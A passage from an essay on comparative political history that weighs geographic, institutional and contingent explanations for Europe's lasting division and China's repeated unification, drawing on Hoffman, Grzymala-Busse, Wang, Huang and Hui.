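Seas and mountains preserve division in the fractured-land simulation, but in Hoffman's model distance raises b, the fixed cost of fighting. In the example, when b is 10, the contest ends once one ruler's costs are about 2.2 times the other's. When b is 20, it ends at about 1.2 times, and at 25 only perfectly matched rulers will fight. Distance therefore makes the tournament harder to sustain, and it also makes copying harder. Eloranta accordingly lists short distances among European rulers' advantages.

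The formula becomes unrealistic when distances are very large. With the fixed cost b at 26, two equal rulers would both lose by fighting each other, but either would gain 74 if he fought and the other did not. Taken literally, the model implies that one of them takes the whole prize. Real rulers on opposite sides of an ocean could stay at home and keep what they had, but the model rules out that outcome whenever the prize is worth more than the fixed cost.

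Both ideas about distance can be right because they apply at different ranges. This resembles Diamond's point about Europe's moderate barriers. England and France were close enough to fight regularly and copy each other's ships, but the Channel helped keep either from absorbing the other.

When powers from separate tournaments fought each other, the gap in military ability could be very large. The Portuguese took the port of Malacca, in Southeast Asia, although its defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one. In 1568 their fortress there withstood a besieging force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies. Isolation had protected Asian states from European armies for centuries, but it had also kept them out of the wars through which those armies improved.

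Rivalry can also continue when wars become rare. After 1815 Europe's great powers fought each other much less often, but they kept spending heavily on their militaries and improved their weapons through research instead of battlefield experience. Hoffman wrote a second version of the model for this period, which he calls an armed peace. It suggests that frequent war mattered mainly because, before 1800, fighting was the best available way to learn.

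### Hoffman's own explanation of Europe's division

In the fourth chapter of his book, Hoffman asks why Europe had so many warring states. He rejects mountains as the explanation, since China has more of them, and he also rejects Europe's peninsulas and the family ties between its royal houses. He instead credits political history, a form of path dependence in which early events set each part of Eurasia on its own course. A powerful Chinese empire formed early in East Asia, and later rulers there were drawn towards unity. Hoffman told the History News Network that for centuries after the fall of Rome, Western Europe had nothing we would call a state. He compares the period to present-day Somalia and Afghanistan.

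These conditions rewarded violent leaders. Hoffman draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which holds that people acquire beliefs and preferences by imitating what is common or successful. The Franks and later the Normans cultivated a reputation for brutality, and in his account the elites who succeeded them inherited the high value they placed on victory. His second cause is Western Christianity, because the popes worked to prevent anyone from restoring Charlemagne's empire.

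Hoffman thinks Europe and China could have turned out differently. In the History News Network interview, he suggests that a dominant power might have arisen in Europe if Charlemagne's empire had held together for one more generation, and that China might have stayed divided if the Mongols had never invaded. The first claim contradicts Scheidel, who finds no small change that would have made the Frankish empire last.

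Reviewers have found this chapter less convincing than the rest of the book. The *Insight Turkey* reviewer points out that, by Hoffman's own account, the popes took advantage of existing fragmentation and then made it worse, so the papacy cannot have been the original cause. The reviewer also thinks Hoffman overlooks the Ottomans. In 1525 Charles V's generals captured the French king, Francis I, who asked Sultan Süleyman for help. The Ottomans allied with France, besieged Vienna in 1529, and supported other opponents of the Habsburgs in the following centuries.

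This objection exposes a gap in the model as well as in the history. The model has only two rulers and a fixed ratio of costs, so it leaves no room for balancing against the stronger one, which could keep the weaker one fighting. In the example, a ruler with costs of 3 drops out against a rival with costs of 1. If an ally's help reduced his costs to 2, the threshold would fall from 160 to 90 and he would fight. Such help may explain how France survived against Charles V, and how later coalitions survived against France, better than similar costs do.

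The historian Elizabeth Heath, reviewing the book for H-France in 2018, argues more generally that Hoffman's idea of culture explains how habits persist much better than how they change, and that he covers the political changes in Europe between 1512 and 1815 in a few sentences about "political learning". Those changes matter for his theory because the tournament needed rulers who could spend heavily. The warlords who followed Rome may have valued victory highly, but they collected few taxes, and a warlike tradition alone doesn't explain how Europe got from them to rulers with large budgets.

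In his 2017 review, Scheidel accepts the tournament argument and calls his disagreement a quibble, though it concerns the ultimate cause. He agrees that Europe's rugged land and irregular coastline did not produce its many states, and dismisses claims that they did as "lazy". But he thinks Hoffman goes too far in ruling out geography altogether, because western Europe was much better sheltered from the steppe than the other regions in the book. Two years later, in *Escape from Rome*, Scheidel counted coastlines and mountains among the ultimate causes after all.

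Hoffman has since moved part of the way towards him. In a post introducing his new book, *Why Europe?*, Hoffman (2026) names four ultimate causes of northwestern Europe's early economic growth: its history, its religion, its intellectual heritage and its distance from the steppes. He does not claim that these causes also explain Europe's division. Still, the list includes geography, which his 2015 explanation excluded.

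## Institutional explanations from the Church to the Chinese examinations

Hoffman treats the popes as a secondary cause of Europe's division. Other scholars explain the political histories of both Europe and China mainly through organisations and rules. Their best argument is that the land stayed the same while the political map changed. Europe had nearly twice as many states in 1300 as in 900, and China, mostly divided before 1280, was then united almost without a break until 1911. The fractured-land simulation shows that fixed terrain can produce slow consolidation, but in its baseline version the number of European states falls over time, so it does not explain the increase.

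Western Europe was already divided by about 500 CE, and Qin unified China in 221 BCE. Institutions that arose later cannot have caused either event, though they may have kept Europe from reuniting or helped China stay united.

### How popes weakened emperors

Many political scientists believe that war built Europe's states by eliminating weak ones and forcing the rest to tax. As the sociologist Charles Tilly put it, "war made the state and the state made war". Grzymala-Busse (2024), in *Tilly Goes to Church*, argues that this theory starts too late. In her account, medieval popes deliberately broke up the power of rulers who threatened the Church's independence, above all the Holy Roman Emperors.

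In the mid-eleventh century the emperors were more powerful than the popes. Henry III had effectively appointed four popes. After his death in 1056 his heirs were too weak to interfere, and in 1059 reformers in Rome gave the cardinals the right to elect the pope. Pope Gregory VII then forbade rulers to appoint bishops. Bishops collected taxes, judged disputes and defended territory, and emperors relied on them as a counterweight to the great nobles. Unlike a noble, a bishop could not leave his office to a son, so an emperor who chose the bishops regained control of a bishop's lands each time the office became vacant.

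Henry IV kept appointing bishops, and Gregory excommunicated him in 1076. German nobles began to desert Henry, he had to beg the pope's forgiveness, and his enemies elected a rival king. When the pope excommunicated him again in 1080, the nobles stayed loyal. Excommunication therefore worked only when a ruler's own nobles acted on it. The Concordat of Worms, a settlement reached in 1122, gave the Church the right to choose bishops.

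Later popes relied more on money and allies. The Hohenstaufen emperors, who came to power in 1138, wanted both northern Italy and Sicily, which would have surrounded the pope's lands. Popes allied with the cities of northern Italy, paid for armies, and declared crusades against Emperor Frederick II and two of his sons. Innocent IV sold the right to invade Sicily to the English king for £90,000. When the king failed to pay, the papacy gave Sicily to a French prince, Charles of Anjou, whose victories ended the dynasty in 1268.

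While the emperors fought in Italy, German princes and Italian cities took over imperial powers and kept them. The Empire had no central taxation, courts or parliament until about 1500, later than Sweden or Poland. Popes treated other kingdoms more gently. They wanted England neutral and usually had France as an ally, so English and French kings could consolidate their rule and copy the Church's methods of keeping accounts, collecting taxes and running courts. Grzymala-Busse's *Sacred Foundations* (2023) presents the Church as both a rival of kings and a model for their governments.

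This combination probably did more to preserve division than weakness everywhere would have. A conqueror setting out from Paris would meet well-organised kingdoms in England and Spain, while the emperor could not mobilise his large territory.

### Measuring papal conflict

To test the argument, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christian Europe into 100-by-100-kilometre squares and counted the state borders that crossed each one. A square wholly inside one state scored zero.

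Her measure of papal conflict counts four kinds of event over rolling five-year periods: wars that popes funded or directed through others, attempts to depose rulers, crusades against political enemies, and attacks that popes led or financed themselves. It also includes fighting over the Papal States. One incident can count more than once, so a proxy war combined with an attempt to depose a ruler who had invaded the Papal States scores three.

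She then compared each square with itself over time and removed changes common to all squares in a given year. This rules out elevation, soil or distance from the coast as a direct explanation, because they hardly changed. Terrain could still have influenced the result if its effect grew or shrank over the centuries.

| Period and other factors included | Extra borders per papal incident | Effect of war between secular rulers |
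|---|---|---|
| 1000–1350, no other factors | 0.14 | None detected |
| 1000–1350, with parliaments, towns and membership of the Empire | 0.18 | None detected |
| 1000–1350, with self-governing towns and inheritance by the eldest son as well | 0.21 | None detected |
| 1450–1750, with all of these factors | 0.46 | None detected |

In the medieval period, every five or so additional papal incidents in a square were associated with one more border across it. The link was stronger inside the Holy Roman Empire than outside it, as her argument predicts. Inheritance by the eldest son was associated with more borders, although one might expect it to keep realms whole. She explains that medieval royal marriages mostly sealed alliances and rarely merged territories permanently.

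The effect for 1450–1750 disappears when she accounts for which areas were Protestant. Nearly all papal conflict in those centuries belonged to the Reformation wars, so the data cannot separate the two. Her full dataset has more than 105,000 observations, but the medieval regressions use only 1,650, and the regression for the whole period from 1000 to 1800 uses only 456. The medieval estimates deserve more weight than the whole-period estimate, which rests on fewer observations and is about twenty times as large.

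Popes might also have chosen to fight rulers whose lands were already fragmenting. Grzymala-Busse replies that they targeted the most powerful ruler they faced, and that the Empire broke up after their campaigns intensified in the late twelfth century. This is a good answer for Germany but a weaker one for northern Italy, where towns were already taking control in the two decades after Henry III's death, when the region had no resident ruler.

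Some reviewers doubt the project as a whole. Dufouleur (2023), in *The ecclesiastic roots of the modern state*, considers it the revival of an old argument that faces several obstacles. G. R. Evans (2023), reviewing *Sacred Foundations* for the Church Times, found lively insights in it but noted that its argument relies on other scholars' work.

### Did the division create the papacy?

Papal conflict may explain much of the rise in the number of states after 900, but not the earlier rise between 600 and 900. Justinian's reconquest failed in the sixth century and Charlemagne's empire broke up in 888, long before any pope could organise a coalition against an emperor.

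Koyama goes further and treats the Church's political power as a product of Europe's division. Byzantium and Russia were also Christian, but their rulers controlled their churches. Scheidel argues that a surviving Roman Empire would have controlled its church in the same way. On this view, popes could play kings against each other only because Europe already had several kings.

Both accounts can be right if division first made the papacy independent and the papacy then deepened the division. Grzymala-Busse's evidence is strongest for the second step. It also corrects the usual account that war steadily reduced the number of European states after 1500. Germany and Italy stayed divided until the nineteenth century, and she argues that princes and cities that had gained from the medieval conflicts kept both regions divided long after the popes had lost their power.

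### Land, nobles and estates

By the time popes looked for local allies, powerful nobles were easy to find. Once taxation had decayed, kings in western Europe paid for soldiers largely by granting land in return for military service. Many medievalists now avoid the word "feudalism" because it suggests a more uniform system than ever existed. Land grants mattered for empire-building because the men who fought for a king lived from land that he could not easily take back.

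Koyama calls the result an unbundling of power. Kings kept the title to rule, landed families held most of the wealth and soldiers, and the Church held moral authority. A Chinese rebel who captured the capital and the tax offices could hope to govern, but a European conqueror who defeated a king still had to win over or subdue every noble below him.

European kings therefore bargained, offering rights and a say in decisions in exchange for money and troops. These negotiations eventually took place in estates, assemblies that represented nobles, clergy and townsmen. In 2013 the political scientists Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney studied the effects by comparing how long rulers stayed in power. European kings began to outlast rulers in the Islamic world in the ninth century. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to bargaining with landed nobles, which was less necessary for Muslim rulers because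 they relied on imported slave soldiers.

Their evidence concerns the stability of individual thrones, so it bears on the number of states only indirectly. A secure king with a loyal nobility is hard to conquer. Estates also made it harder to merge kingdoms, since a ruler who inherited several had to negotiate with each assembly, as Charles V did. Before that, they had probably helped unify the individual kingdoms. In Grzymala-Busse's medieval data, squares whose states held more frequent parliaments had fewer borders.

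Land grants for service spread under the Franks between the eighth and tenth centuries. That is too late to explain the end of Roman rule, but it may help explain why the Carolingians and the German emperors failed. Parliaments appeared only in the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries, after Europe had been divided for more than six hundred years, so they can only have preserved the division.

China's history suggests that granting land to lords is not enough to keep a region divided permanently. In the eleventh century BCE the Zhou kings gave territories to relatives and allies. Their descendants became independent rulers and fought each other for centuries, until the state of Qin conquered them all.

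### Cities that could pay for their independence

A belt of rich towns, many of them self-governing, ran from central Italy to northern Germany. Scott Abramson argued in 2017 that wealth let small states like these survive, because a rich city could build walls, borrow money and hire soldiers. In his data on European states, many small ones survived well into the period when, according to the war theory, large states should have absorbed them.

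Grzymala-Busse accepts that towns mattered but thinks the conflict between popes and emperors explains why so many became independent. Both sides granted towns new privileges to win their support, and towns took over governing when imperial officials left. In her data, map squares with more papal conflict in the medieval period were more likely to have self-governing towns. The Church did not always welcome the towns' independence. The townspeople of Laon, in France, murdered their bishop in 1112, and the citizens of Rome rebelled against the pope in the 1140s.

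The number of German towns grew from about 250 in 1200 to more than a thousand a century later, when the Empire was already breaking up. Towns may therefore have preserved small states without having created the first ones. Abramson recognises that geography also influenced where towns grew. He used variations in climate to predict which places could support large urban populations, and found more small states there. His argument is therefore partly geographic, with terrain and climate affecting the size of states through trade and wealth.

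Wealth did not guarantee survival. Koyama points out that the rich city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy attracted predators and found it increasingly hard to afford their defence. Small states probably lasted longest where large neighbours also kept each other in check, as they did around the Low Countries and the Rhineland.

### Officials who could be moved

Chinese emperors tried to prevent anyone from gaining the kind of local power that European nobles and cities had. After 221 BCE, the Qin dynasty divided the country into districts run by officials whom the throne appointed, paid and could dismiss. Later dynasties refined the system, and under the Ming and Qing an official could not serve in his home province and usually moved on after about three years. This gave him little time to build a following, and he had no right to leave his post to his son.

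This arrangement preserved unity only while the emperor controlled the army and the money. After the An Lushan rebellion began in 755, the Tang court let generals and local officials across China raise their own troops, and military governors became nearly independent in many provinces. Emperors won back much of their control in the ninth century by rotating governors and appointing civilians. New uprisings and warlordism began around 880, and by 907 the dynasty had fallen. Officials who kept their own soldiers and taxes behaved much like European nobles, whatever the law required.

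Appointed officials existed in some of the warring states before 221 BCE, so they could have helped cause the first unification. That argument depends on whether Qin's reforms were better than its rivals'. Appointed officials governed nationwide only after the conquest, and the system then became part of what later dynasties preserved or rebuilt.

### One script for many languages

Qin also standardised Chinese writing. The characters mainly stand for words or parts of words, so speakers of mutually unintelligible varieties of Chinese could read the same order. An official from the far south could govern a northern county in writing even if he needed help to talk to its people. The shared written language gave educated families everywhere the same classics and the same idea of a well-ordered empire.

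The script probably made a large empire cheaper to run, but a shared script did not by itself keep people under one ruler. Korea, Japan and Vietnam used Chinese characters for centuries while governing themselves. Educated Europeans shared Latin, so a scholar in Kraków could write to one in Paris. Scheidel counts the Church's Latin among the forces that held European culture together, but it did not produce a European state.

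Shared writing, like appointed officials, came partly before unification and partly after it. The warring states wrote in related forms of Chinese before Qin conquered them, which may have made their merger easier. Unification produced the single official standard after 221 BCE, and that standard then helped preserve unity.

### How examinations tied families to the throne

China's civil service examination grew out of older practices. Under the Han, local officials nominated men who then took a test in the capital. From the third century, officials graded men by quality, but powerful families soon controlled the grading and gave their own members the best grades. Testing never stopped, though, and northern rulers began to rely on it again from the late fifth century, about a hundred years before the Sui reunited China. In 622 the Tang allowed men to apply without an official's nomination.

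Wang and Yang, in *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System*, stress that the process was slow and that nobody foresaw its consequences. Only about 8 percent of men entering the bureaucracy in the seventh century had passed an examination. The Song dynasty made the system much larger and stricter. Clerks covered candidates' names and copied their papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and quotas gave each region a share of the places. By the Ming, more than 80 percent of top ministers had an examination background.

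Old political families lost influence as the examination system grew. Before the thirteenth century, about half of all ministers obtained a government post for at least one son. After the sixteenth century, about 6 percent did. Gaps in the records make both figures uncertain, but the share also falls when Wang and Yang count only the best-documented posts.

Examinations could have kept China together in two ways. They made officials replaceable, since many qualified men were waiting for each post, and an official who owed his rank to the emperor had no independent base from which to defy him. They also gave families in every region a reason to want the empire to survive. Around 1700, roughly 500,000 men in China were qualified to sit the provincial examinations, about one in every 540 people. Preparing for the examinations took years, and could lead to a post only if an imperial government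 existed to hire those who passed.

In Aeon's *Why Chinese minds still bear the long shadow of Keju* (Keju is the Chinese name for the examinations), Yasheng Huang argues more broadly that the state absorbed so much of the country's talent that organised religion and commerce could not rival it. This would explain why China had no equivalent of the papacy, whose power rested partly on its near-monopoly of educated clerks.

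The order of events casts some doubt on this. In 845 a Tang emperor closed thousands of Buddhist monasteries and sent their monks and nuns back to ordinary life, and no Buddhist leader could raise an army against him. At the time, the examinations supplied only a minority of officials. Chinese rulers could evidently subdue a rich religious organisation before the examinations dominated recruitment, perhaps because they already ruled a unified country.

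### Did examinations make dynasties last?

In *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* (2022), Yasheng Huang and Clair Yang tested part of the argument on data from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). They wanted to explain why Chinese emperors, despite never having to share power with a parliament, ruled longer than European rulers. They argue that examinations reduced conflict within the elite by keeping wealthy and well-connected families from accumulating power.

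Huang and Yang studied 12,752 examination candidates. They judged a family's wealth by its number of wives and its political connections by the father's official position. At the first two levels, neither made a noticeable difference to a candidate's results. At the highest level, where the emperor's government decided who would get the best posts, candidates from wealthier families did worse. Huang and Yang suspect that the examiners deliberately discriminated against these candidates because rich landowners were best placed to threaten the throne.

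The number of wives is a rough measure of wealth. More importantly, the study's outcome variable is examination rank, so it shows that the system could hold back powerful families but not that this prolonged a dynasty. Huang and Yang rely on a companion paper for that claim. It finds that rulers in China and some other East Asian countries lasted longer and were deposed less often when more men passed the examinations.

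The dates are a problem for that link. By their own figures, Chinese rulers became more secure mainly between the seventh and tenth centuries. If only 8 percent of new officials in the seventh century came through the examinations, something else must have produced the first part of the improvement. The data on rulers are also disputed. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned comparison of several datasets, reports that one of them shows no long-run trend in how long Chinese rulers lasted.

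Yuhua Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, instead attributes rulers' survival to customs of marriage and inheritance. He studied more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800. Chinese emperors had many wives and so rarely lacked a son, while European kings could recognise only the children of one marriage at a time. On this account, emperors were safe because their successors were clear, and the examinations contributed little.

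An emperor could also be secure without ruling a united country. The Song ran the most extensive examinations China had yet seen and never controlled the far north. Korea and Vietnam held their own examinations, which tied educated families there to their own kings. Examinations strengthened whichever ruler held them, so they could stabilise a divided East Asia as well as a united one.

As the throne became more secure, officials became less safe. In *Noble No More*, Chen, Fan and Huang (2023) followed the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644 and found that in the examination era members of the elite were more vulnerable to purges outside the law and lived shorter lives. The old nobility had been able to restrain emperors, but the officials who replaced it could not. Chen and colleagues compare groups before and after the examinations arrived, a method that works best when a change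 is sudden. Wang and Yang's finding of a gradual rise makes it harder to attribute the purges to the examinations alone.

### Families in the capital and families at home

Yuhua Wang's later work looks at how elite families were connected. VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, a summary of his 2022 book, begins with the very different fortunes of nearly 300 emperors. The Kangxi Emperor reigned for 62 years, while the last ruler of the Jin dynasty lasted less than a day in 1234.

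Under the Tang, the greatest families lived in the two capitals and married into families with interests all over the country. They were willing to support a strong central government because it could protect those interests. But because they knew each other so well, they could also combine against an emperor. Wang calls this the sovereign's dilemma, since an elite united enough to build a strong state can also overthrow its ruler.

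The uprisings that began around 880 destroyed many of the capital families. Their successors married closer to home and relied on their own kin for protection, so they had less reason to pay for a strong central state. They were also too scattered to act together against the throne, which made emperors safer even as their governments weakened. This fits the low taxes of the Qing.

Scattered elites were not enough to keep China whole. After the 880s the Tang fell, and by Chen and Ma's reckoning China stayed divided for centuries, until the Mongols reunited it by force. Local families with no allies elsewhere could not easily lead a breakaway state once a dynasty had conquered them, but they also could not stop an invader or reunite the country. The elite networks Wang describes may help explain why the dynasties that followed reunification lasted so long.

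### Rebuilding a state after a collapse

One Chinese reform that might explain reunification did come before it. In 485–486 the Northern Wei dynasty, which ruled northern China, took direct control of the countryside from powerful local families. It compensated them with high positions in the central government, and they entered many of these through the older form of examination. Rulers who had depended on local strongmen could now tax and recruit more widely. The Sui inherited this stronger northern state and used it to conquer the south in 589. Western European kings were then losing the ability to tax and had no comparable offices to offer their nobles.

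The reform is more likely to have caused reunification than the later examinations, which mostly served dynasties that had already won. Its founders also had the Han state as a model. Huang and Yang note that every later dynasty, including those of foreign conquerors, followed the basic Han design. A new ruler could reopen the same kinds of offices and hire men trained in the same texts, so rebuilding an empire was faster than creating one from scratch.

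Geography may help explain this reform too. The family that founded the Northern Wei came from the steppe, and its cavalry had conquered the north before its officials reorganised it. Open plains made the conquered land easier to hold together and tax. Terrain and nomads may therefore have given the reformers their opportunity, but the reformers did not have to use it to turn local strongmen into officials. Charlemagne also conquered a large territory with strong cavalry, but his successors let their officials become hereditary lords.

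## The case that both outcomes were contingent

If Chinese reformers could have wasted their opportunity and Frankish kings could have used theirs, perhaps neither region had to end up as it did. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, makes the fullest argument for this in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) and the book *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005).

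Hui compares the Chinese states of 656–221 BCE with the European states of 1495–1815. Each period begins with the first contest that drew in most of its region's major powers. In 656 BCE the state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, a large southern state, and in 1495 an alliance formed against the French king, who had invaded Italy. In both regions feudal ties were breaking down, independent states fought each other constantly, and coalitions often stopped whoever looked strongest. Yet the Chinese period ended with a single empire and the European one with Napoleon's defeat.

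Most theories of international politics predict that rival states will stay divided, as Europe's did. In these theories, states join forces against a would-be conqueror, and conquest gets harder as armies move farther from home. Hui accepts that both obstacles exist but argues that a determined state can overcome them.

### Three centuries of balance in China

Both obstacles worked in China for a long time. Alliances led first by Qi and then by Jin held back Chu, and the two sides made peace in 546 BCE. The southeastern state of Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, overreached, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. Jin split into Han, Wei and Zhao in 453. Wei was then the leading power until Qi defeated it in the 350s and 340s. An observer in 360 BCE would have had as much reason to expect lasting division as a European did in 1700.

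Qin was then a second-rank state in the far west that had recently lost land to Wei. In 356 BCE it began reforms, many copied from Wei. It divided its territory into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that court orders reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed nearly everything above subsistence and conscripted the whole male population. Soldiers who won battles received land, honours and servants, while deserters faced torture or death.

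Qin became far more aggressive afterwards. By Hui's count, it started 11 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before 356 BCE and 51 in the 136 years that followed, a rise from about one every 27 years to one every two or three years. To keep its supply lines short, Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next attack.

### Why the alliances against Qin failed

A state facing a rising power can balance against it, or bandwagon with it in the hope of safety or a share of the gains. It can also stay neutral, give up land to gain time, or leave the fighting to others, which political scientists call buck-passing.

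States are tempted to pass the buck because a successful alliance benefits every threatened state, even those that contribute nothing. Suppose six states face a common threat. Survival is worth 12 to each of them, and each state that joins an alliance raises the alliance's chance of success by a sixth but gives up 3 to do so. If all six join, each comes out 9 ahead. But a single state gains only 2 from its own decision to join, less than the 3 it gives up, so none joins and all six fall. If survival were worth 24, each state would gain 4 by joining, and all six would fight. An alliance is therefore more likely once the danger is obvious, but by then its members may be too weak to win.

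Something like this happened in China. From the 330s BCE, diplomats promoted *hezong*, an alliance of the weaker states, but those states had their own ambitions. Of the 95 wars involving great powers between 356 and 221 BCE, 27 were attacks by Qin's six rivals on one another. Qin was also not clearly the main danger, because Qi was stronger until about 288. An alliance did crush a dominant state, Qi, in 284.

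Qin fought 51 wars but faced only eight opposing alliances, which Hui's book dates to between 318 and 241 BCE. Qin defeated or dissolved five of them, while the other three beat Qin without doing lasting damage. Four of the alliances began before Qi's collapse in 284 and four in the 63 years after it, so the states did not cooperate more often once Qin had become the obvious threat.

Qin also worked to break up alliances, a strategy called *lianheng*. In 312 BCE it promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he abandoned his alliance with Qi. The king did so but received only six *li*. He attacked Qin in anger, suffered two heavy defeats and lost 600 *li* of his own, and Qi did not intervene. During a long war with Zhao, Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have a capable commander dismissed, and Zhao's army suffered a disastrous defeat in 260.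 By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system.

Strictly speaking, few of these choices were bandwagoning. Han and Wei gave up land without fighting, and Zhao made peace with Qin in 279 so that Qin could invade Chu. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the last decades of the struggle, thought both main options were hopeless, because states that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece and states that helped weak neighbours wore out their own armies.

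Hui believes the outcome was still open as late as 247 BCE. That year an alliance under the sole command of a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Hui considers unification more or less inevitable only after that. Qin conquered the six remaining states one by one between 230 and 221.

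This episode meets Scheidel's standard for counterfactuals about Europe, since a king ignoring a rumour would be a very small change to history. But it shows only that Qin might have failed. Another state could have unified China a century later with the same reforms and tricks. Hui's evidence that luck and skill decided who won is stronger than the evidence that China could have stayed divided for good.

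### Europe's borrowed armies

European rulers had the same incentive to grow stronger. Hui argues that most of them chose "self-weakening expedients", raising men and money quickly through private contractors, lenders and office-holders.

| What a ruler needed | Qin | France and the Habsburgs for most of 1495–1789 | Long-run cost of the European method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripts from its own population | Mercenaries hired through military contractors | Unpaid troops mutinied or surrendered |
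| Money | Taxes on registered households | Loans, and contractors who collected taxes | Lenders took over future tax revenue |
| Officials | Appointment by merit | Sale of public offices | Office-holders kept part of the revenue |

France had begun differently. In the 1440s Charles VII created a standing cavalry and raised taxes steeply while fighting the English, but he also kept mercenaries in his infantry and sold offices. After 1494 his successors wanted money quickly for wars in Italy, and borrowing was easier than building a tax administration. The choice was hard to reverse because the crown could not take back offices without compensating their owners. France's main rivals, the Habsburgs, used the same methods. Neither side could decisively defeat the other, and wars often ended close to where they had begun.

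Stronger states appeared later. Prussia and Russia reformed their armies and administrations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the French Revolution brought conscription, direct rule and national taxation. Hui thinks that in 1810 Napoleon was close to putting Europe on China's path. She attributes his failure partly to timing, because the reforms were new to Europe and alarmed everyone at once, whereas Qin's had seemed like more of the same for decades. The territories France conquered were also harder to absorb because their administrations were weaker than those of China's warring states.

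France also depended on its allies. Napoleon took about 600,000 men into Russia in 1812, and allies supplied half the troops and resources. Qin's king sent a reported 600,000 against Chu in 226–223 BCE and raised all of them at home. France alone had about 25 million people, probably more than all the warring states together. Ancient army figures are rough, but even half the reported number would have been a larger share of Qin's population than 300,000 was of France's. Because he relied on allies, Napoleon also could not kill captured armies, as Qin did to keep beaten enemies from recovering. Prussia and Austria rebuilt their forces and turned on him.

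Britain complicates the theory because it borrowed heavily and won. Hui counts its public debt as a strengthening reform because the state itself mobilised the population's savings. The distinction is reasonable, but Britain's success could easily influence how a historian classifies its loans. Hui also has to explain why European rulers could use these expedients at all. Her book links them partly to a money economy in which people could buy and sell public functions. If cities and trade made borrowing easy, and geography affected where cities grew, then the choice of expedients was less accidental than it appears.

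### The reply from geography

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues object that Qin's rivals made the same reforms. That alone does not refute Hui, who writes that all six rivals had tried parts of the programme. She argues that Qin carried it out more completely, and that by the time the others saw the need to catch up, all except Zhao had lost too many men and too much land to do so.

The objection about alliances is more serious. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues believe that in China, whoever held the northern plain was too strong to resist, so it made sense for other states to side with that power rather than ally against it. This is a conjecture, because the states in their simulation cannot form alliances.

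The conjecture fits the third century CE better than the third century BCE. After the Han dynasty fell, the state of Wei (a different Wei from the one Qin conquered) held the northern plain from the start, and its two southern rivals could not hold out. Qin, by contrast, began in a valley west of the plain. When the anti-Qin alliances failed between 318 and 247 BCE, the plain was still divided among several states, and Qin did not finish conquering it until the 220s. Qin's control of the plain therefore resulted from the failed alliances and cannot have caused most of them.

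Geography might still explain part of Qin's advantage. Mountains protected Qin, while its rivals on the plain could easily attack each other because few obstacles lay between them. Hui thinks terrain mattered less. She points out that the lands Qin unified contained the Qin and Taihang mountains and the Yellow, Huai and Yangtze rivers, which had helped create separate states. But her list of barriers does not address the fractured-land simulation, which suggests that the position of barriers matters more than their number.

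### What the first empire left behind

Even if Qin won partly by luck, its victory could have had lasting effects through path dependence. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, within fifteen years of unifying China, but Hui argues that its offices and armies made it much easier for the Han to rebuild the empire. The standard script and the ideal of a single ruler also survived. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues add that people who live under one state for generations may come to see themselves as one people, as the conquered Italians came to see themselves as Romans. They suggest adding this effect to their model in future work.

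A simple urn model shows how powerful the process can be. The urn starts with one red ball, for unity, and one blue ball, for division. Each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The chance that the first five draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6, or one in six, compared with one in 32 for five heads from a fair coin.

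If two regions start with identical urns, the chance that one draws five reds and the other five blues is about 5.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for two coins. Path dependence can therefore make regions that started out the same look completely different. For the same reason, a long record of unity is weak evidence that unity was likely at the beginning.

The process was not automatic in China. The early Han emperors ran only part of the country through appointed officials and left much of the east to kings. Hui compares this arrangement to "one country, two systems". In 154 BCE seven of the kings rebelled, and the dynasty had to defeat them before it could govern the whole empire as Qin had.

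Rome is harder to explain with this theory. It too left a widely shared written language, a body of law and an admired model of empire, and Charlemagne and later German kings took the title of emperor, yet Europe stayed divided. Koyama sees division there as self-reinforcing, which would explain why the Roman legacy faded. But if path dependence explains both China's reunification and Europe's division, a further cause is needed to explain why the two regions took different directions. The most plausible candidate is that the land tax survived in China but was lost in western Europe.

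### The Song as the hard case

If the legacy of earlier empires had been enough to restore unity, its effect should have been strongest under the Song dynasty (960–1279). The Song had the common script, a strong central bureaucracy and an extensive examination system. They also had the predicted geographic advantage of a base on the northern plain, and by 979 they had conquered the remaining southern kingdoms and their last rival in north China.

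The Song got no further in the north because the Liao, an empire founded by the Khitan people of the northeastern steppe, held the area around modern Beijing. After a treaty in 1005, the Song paid the Liao silver and silk every year. A third state, the Western Xia, controlled the northwest. In 1127 the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria who had founded the Jin dynasty, captured the Song capital and took the whole northern plain. The Song court moved south, and the two states shared most of China for the next century.

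The Jin period is evidence against the idea that whoever held the northern plain could not be resisted. The Jin held it for about a hundred years but failed to cross the Yangtze when they tried to conquer the south in 1161. By then China's economic centre had moved south, so the plain no longer gave its holder the same advantage. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues write only that a strong northern state "would often" subdue its rivals, and they list the Southern Song among China's long periods of division.

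On the unification index, China under the Song and the Jin was closer to Europe than to a single empire. If each held 45 percent of the land, and the Western Xia and the southwestern kingdom of Dali held 5 percent each, the index would be about 0.41. The baseline simulation's average for China is well above that by 1200.

The Song also repeated some of the diplomatic mistakes that Qin's rivals had made. In the 1120s they joined the rising Jin against the Liao, and the Jin then turned on them. In 1234 they helped the Mongols destroy the Jin, and within about a year they were at war with the Mongols. Both times they hoped to recover lost land and helped remove the state that stood between them and a stronger enemy.

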